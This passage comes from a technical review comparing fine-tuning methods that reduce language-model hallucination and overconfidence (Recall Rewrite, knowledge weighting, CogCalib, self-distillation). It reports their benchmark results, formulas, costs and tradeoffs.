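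Recall Rewrite looks even better on the study's FActScores, which rise from 34.1 to 76.4 on biographies. But this version of the metric, unlike the original, counts every refusal as fully accurate. Without that credit, the scores would be about 34 and 52.

Refusal examples account for much of the remaining gain. When the team kept only 100 of the 302, the model declined 66 biographies instead of 252, and its share of supported claims fell to 43.9%, slightly below the claim filter's. On WildHalu, Recall Rewrite still scored slightly higher than the claim filter, at 82.8%. Two more lenient versions of the recall test did worse than the claim filter on both benchmarks.

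But refusal examples work only if the other training responses stay within the model's knowledge. In a separate experiment, the team kept all 302 refusal examples and varied how many of the remaining knowledge-dependent claims the model knew. When it knew all of them, the model declined to write 214 biographies, and 51.8% of the claims it made were supported. When it knew half, it declined 13, and 39.5% of its claims were supported. When it knew none, it declined 4, and 39.1% were supported, so the damage seems to level off well before all the training claims are unknown. The training responses with more unknown claims were also shorter, which may have affected the results.

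The results were similar for OLMo 3 7B. Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims from 77.9% to 82.7% on WildHalu and from 37.3% to 47.3% on biographies, while the number of refused biography requests rose from 3 to 120. OLMo's official model, which had gone through preference training and reinforcement learning, reached 78.5% on WildHalu and 51.8% on biographies.

Recall Rewrite also made Qwen refuse more questions it should have answered. Half the questions in RefuNQ mention things that don't exist. The model refused 79% of these, compared with 51% after training on the original responses, but its refusals of answerable questions rose from about 24% to 47%. General ability changed little, averaging 68.9 across tests of coding, mathematics, instruction following and truthfulness, compared with 69.8 for the original responses and 68.5 for the claim filter. Instruction following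 fell by 3.2 points because the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

The rewriting makes mistakes. For example, one response correctly stated that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. The base model gave the right year in nine of ten answers, but three named the wrong city, so the rewriting deleted the claim. Nearly a fifth of the deleted claims had no answer contradicting them.

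Rewriting can also leave a model's error uncorrected. The model answered 27% ten times when asked what share of the universe's matter is dark matter. The training response gave the right figure, about 85%, but the rewriting method removed it.

### Weighting examples by what the model knows

Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, the method in *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), keeps unknown examples but makes the model learn less from them. The base model answers each training question five times, with three different solved examples in the prompt each time. A second model, Gemma 3 12B, compares the answers with the reference. The share it marks correct is the knowledge score, KS, which sets the example's weight in the training loss:

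$$w_i = \frac{5\,\mathrm{KS}_i + 1}{6}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, L(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here *n* is the number of examples. With five tries per question, a question the model always answers correctly has a weight of 1, one it answers correctly twice has 0.5, and one it never answers correctly has 1/6. In MedQA, a set of medical questions, two thirds of the examples had a score of zero, but they carried only about 41% of the total weight.

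For examples with a score of zero, the method also adds a special token meaning "I don't know" after the reference answer, so the tuned model learns to give an answer and then mark it as doubtful. Replacing the answer with the token lowered accuracy on MedQA from 18.5% to 7.5%, partly because the evaluation counted every "I don't know" response as wrong.

The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B on three sets of questions. HaluEval covers general knowledge and SciQ covers science. Accuracy includes correct answers that the model marks as doubtful. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

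| Test | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, known examples only | Accuracy, weighted | Wrong answers marked | Right answers marked | Accuracy of unmarked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 31.0% | 29.5% | 29.8% | 56.1% | 11.4% | 46% |
| MedQA | 20.4% | 17.2% | 18.5% | 51.1% | 21.6% | 27% |
| SciQ | 62.7% | 63.9% | 62.6% | 22.2% | 3.7% | 67% |

The method mostly identifies false answers rather than preventing them. Ignoring the marked answers to HaluEval raises accuracy from 30% to 46%, but nearly three quarters of the unmarked medical answers are still wrong.

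Weighting also did better than discarding. Without the special token, weighted training averaged 39.2% across the three tests, compared with 38.0% for standard training and 36.9% for training only on known examples. The differences are small, but they suggest that unknown examples can still be useful at a lower weight.

Giving every example the same weight raised the share of correct answers that the model marked as doubtful on HaluEval from 11.4% to 22.3%. One likely reason is that the weighting also applies to the special token that marks doubt. With weighting, the model learns this token at only a sixth of full strength, so it is less likely to produce it.

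The results also depend on how the method checks answers. Exact matching with the reference gave the same verdict as a human annotator on only 63% to 71% of answers, compared with about 93% for Gemma. Using exact matching to compute the scores raised the share of HaluEval examples counted as unknown from 48% to 67%, and the tuned model marked 25.4% of its right answers as doubtful.

The special token is a poor guide to whether a question has an answer. On SelfAware, another mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, the model marked 42% of its responses to answerable questions but only 16% of its responses to unanswerable ones. Some responses to answerable questions were wrong and should have been marked, but every response to an unanswerable question should have been.

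### Penalising confidence only on familiar examples

Wang and colleagues designed CogCalib to counter the overconfidence they had traced to known examples. It trains on every example in the usual way but adds a penalty against high confidence to those that the model already knows:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + I\,\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}, \qquad I = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L(y \mid x) \le t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

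The first term is the standard training loss, α sets the strength of the penalty and *t* is the loss threshold that separates known from unknown examples. One form of the penalty is label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the right answer to the others. With four options and a smoothing factor of 0.1, the target for the right option falls from 1 to 0.925, so training stops raising the model's confidence in it at 92.5%.

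As described earlier, the team chooses the threshold on a small labelled set and updates it during training, for example every epoch. In symbols, it is

$$t^* = \arg\max_t\ \big[\mathrm{TPR}(t) + \mathrm{TNR}(t)\big]$$

where TPR is the share of known questions below the threshold and TNR is the share of unknown questions above it. Plain accuracy would be a worse guide when most questions are known. If 95 of 100 questions are known, a threshold that calls all of them known is 95% accurate but misses every unknown one. A threshold that identifies 90 of the known questions and all 5 unknown ones has the same accuracy, but its sum is 1.95 instead of 1.

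These results are for Llama 3 8B with label smoothing. WinoGrande is a set of commonsense puzzles with a small and a medium training set.

| Training and test data | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, CogCalib | ECE, standard | ECE, CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84.8% | 85.6% | 11.2 | 2.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.4% | 81.6% | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| WinoGrande, small | 78.0% | 80.1% | 20.5 | 8.9 |
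| WinoGrande, medium | 84.5% | 84.5% | 14.8 | 4.1 |
| BoolQ | 90.1% | 90.2% | 9.5 | 2.0 |

CogCalib reduced ECE by more than half on every dataset without reducing accuracy. Combining the predictions of three separately tuned models gave higher accuracy on OpenBookQA (88.0%) but a worse ECE (6.0). It also requires running all three models.

The improvement carried over to other subjects, though less completely. After training on OpenBookQA, the model's ECE on psychology questions from MMLU was 14.8 points with CogCalib and 23.4 without. After training on the open questions in HotpotQA, its ECE on law questions was 15.1 with CogCalib and 28.8 without.

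The choice of penalty needs care, because a small change in strength can remove most of the benefit. Wang and colleagues also tried a penalty that rewards high entropy. On the small WinoGrande set, ECE was 2.4 points at a strength of 0.1 but 18.7 at 0.075, hardly better than standard training.

The team tested whether it matters which examples receive the penalty by applying it either to all of them or to a random group the same size as the group the model already knew. Accuracy fell in both cases. On datasets such as OpenBookQA, where the model knows most of the questions, penalising every example affects only a few more examples than CogCalib does, so some of this drop may be due to chance.

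A clearer test used 1,000 medical training questions that were either all known or all unknown to the model. The penalty had little effect on accuracy in other subjects when the questions were known, but consistently lowered it when they were unknown. To learn an unknown answer, the model has to give it more probability, and the penalty works against that.

Xie and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy when they applied label smoothing to every example. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 79.8%, and ECE fell only from 17.2 to 15.2 points.

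### Staying close to an earlier version of the model

Xie and colleagues penalize the model for moving away from an early version of itself, which doesn't require sorting examples. This penalty alone reduced ECE on ARC-Challenge to 7.5 points at nearly the same accuracy, 81.1%. They add a second term that compares each example's internal vector, taken from the early model, with the average vector for each answer option. An example that lies between two options gets a less certain target. Together, the two terms reduced ECE to 3.6 points at 80.9% accuracy.

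Kaplan and colleagues used almost the same penalty, which they called self-distillation, to stop new facts from damaging old ones. It also preserved answer quality on Alpaca. On AlpacaEval, a judge preferred the model's responses 52.3% of the time with self-distillation, 50.5% with standard training and 47.2% when they updated only the attention layers.

The same type of penalty thus reduced overconfidence in one study and factual forgetting in another. Neither study measured both effects, and their settings differed. Xie and colleagues recommend a weight of 0.1 to 0.3 for the penalty, while Kaplan and colleagues used 1.

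### Cost and coverage

The methods need different information about the model, and few of the studies measured both false statements and confidence.

| Method | What it needs to know | Main extra cost | False statements | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim filter | The model's uncertainty about each claim | A stronger model splits and rewrites every response | Fewer | Not measured |
| Recall Rewrite | Which claims the model can recall | About 115 base-model answers per example, plus a stronger model | Fewer, partly through refusals | Only refusals measured |
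| Knowledge weighting | How often the model answers each question correctly | Five answers and five checks per example | Marks about a fifth to a half | A doubt marker, no ECE |
| CogCalib | Whether the loss on each answer is below a threshold | Regular tests on 80 to 1,000 labelled questions | Not measured in long answers | Lower ECE |
| Self-distillation | Some known examples for the first epoch | A second model runs during training | Less forgetting | Not measured |
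| Early-model penalty (Xie and colleagues) | Which early version is best calibrated | Training and storing the early version | Not measured in long answers | Lower ECE |

CogCalib's main signal takes almost no extra computation, because training already computes the loss on each answer. Recall Rewrite is the most expensive method. The stronger model cost 44 dollars for 3,468 examples, so 100,000 similar examples would cost about 1,270 dollars, and the base model would also have to write more than 11 million short answers. But Recall Rewrite can handle long responses with many facts. Knowledge weighting and CogCalib give each example a single score, and the evidence for them so far comes only from short answers.

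A method that helps with one problem could make the other worse. Recall Rewrite leaves only familiar facts in the training data, and knowledge weighting gives known examples up to six times the weight of unknown ones. CogCalib's experiments suggest both could increase overconfidence, although refusals and doubt markers might offset this. CogCalib, by contrast, trains on unknown facts at full strength and does nothing to prevent the forgetting that can follow once the model fits them.

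Developers could rewrite the responses first and then train with CogCalib's penalty, but nobody has tested that combination. If the rewriting worked, nearly every example would count as known and receive the penalty. The loss threshold would also have to work on long responses, where loss is a much weaker indicator of whether an example is known.
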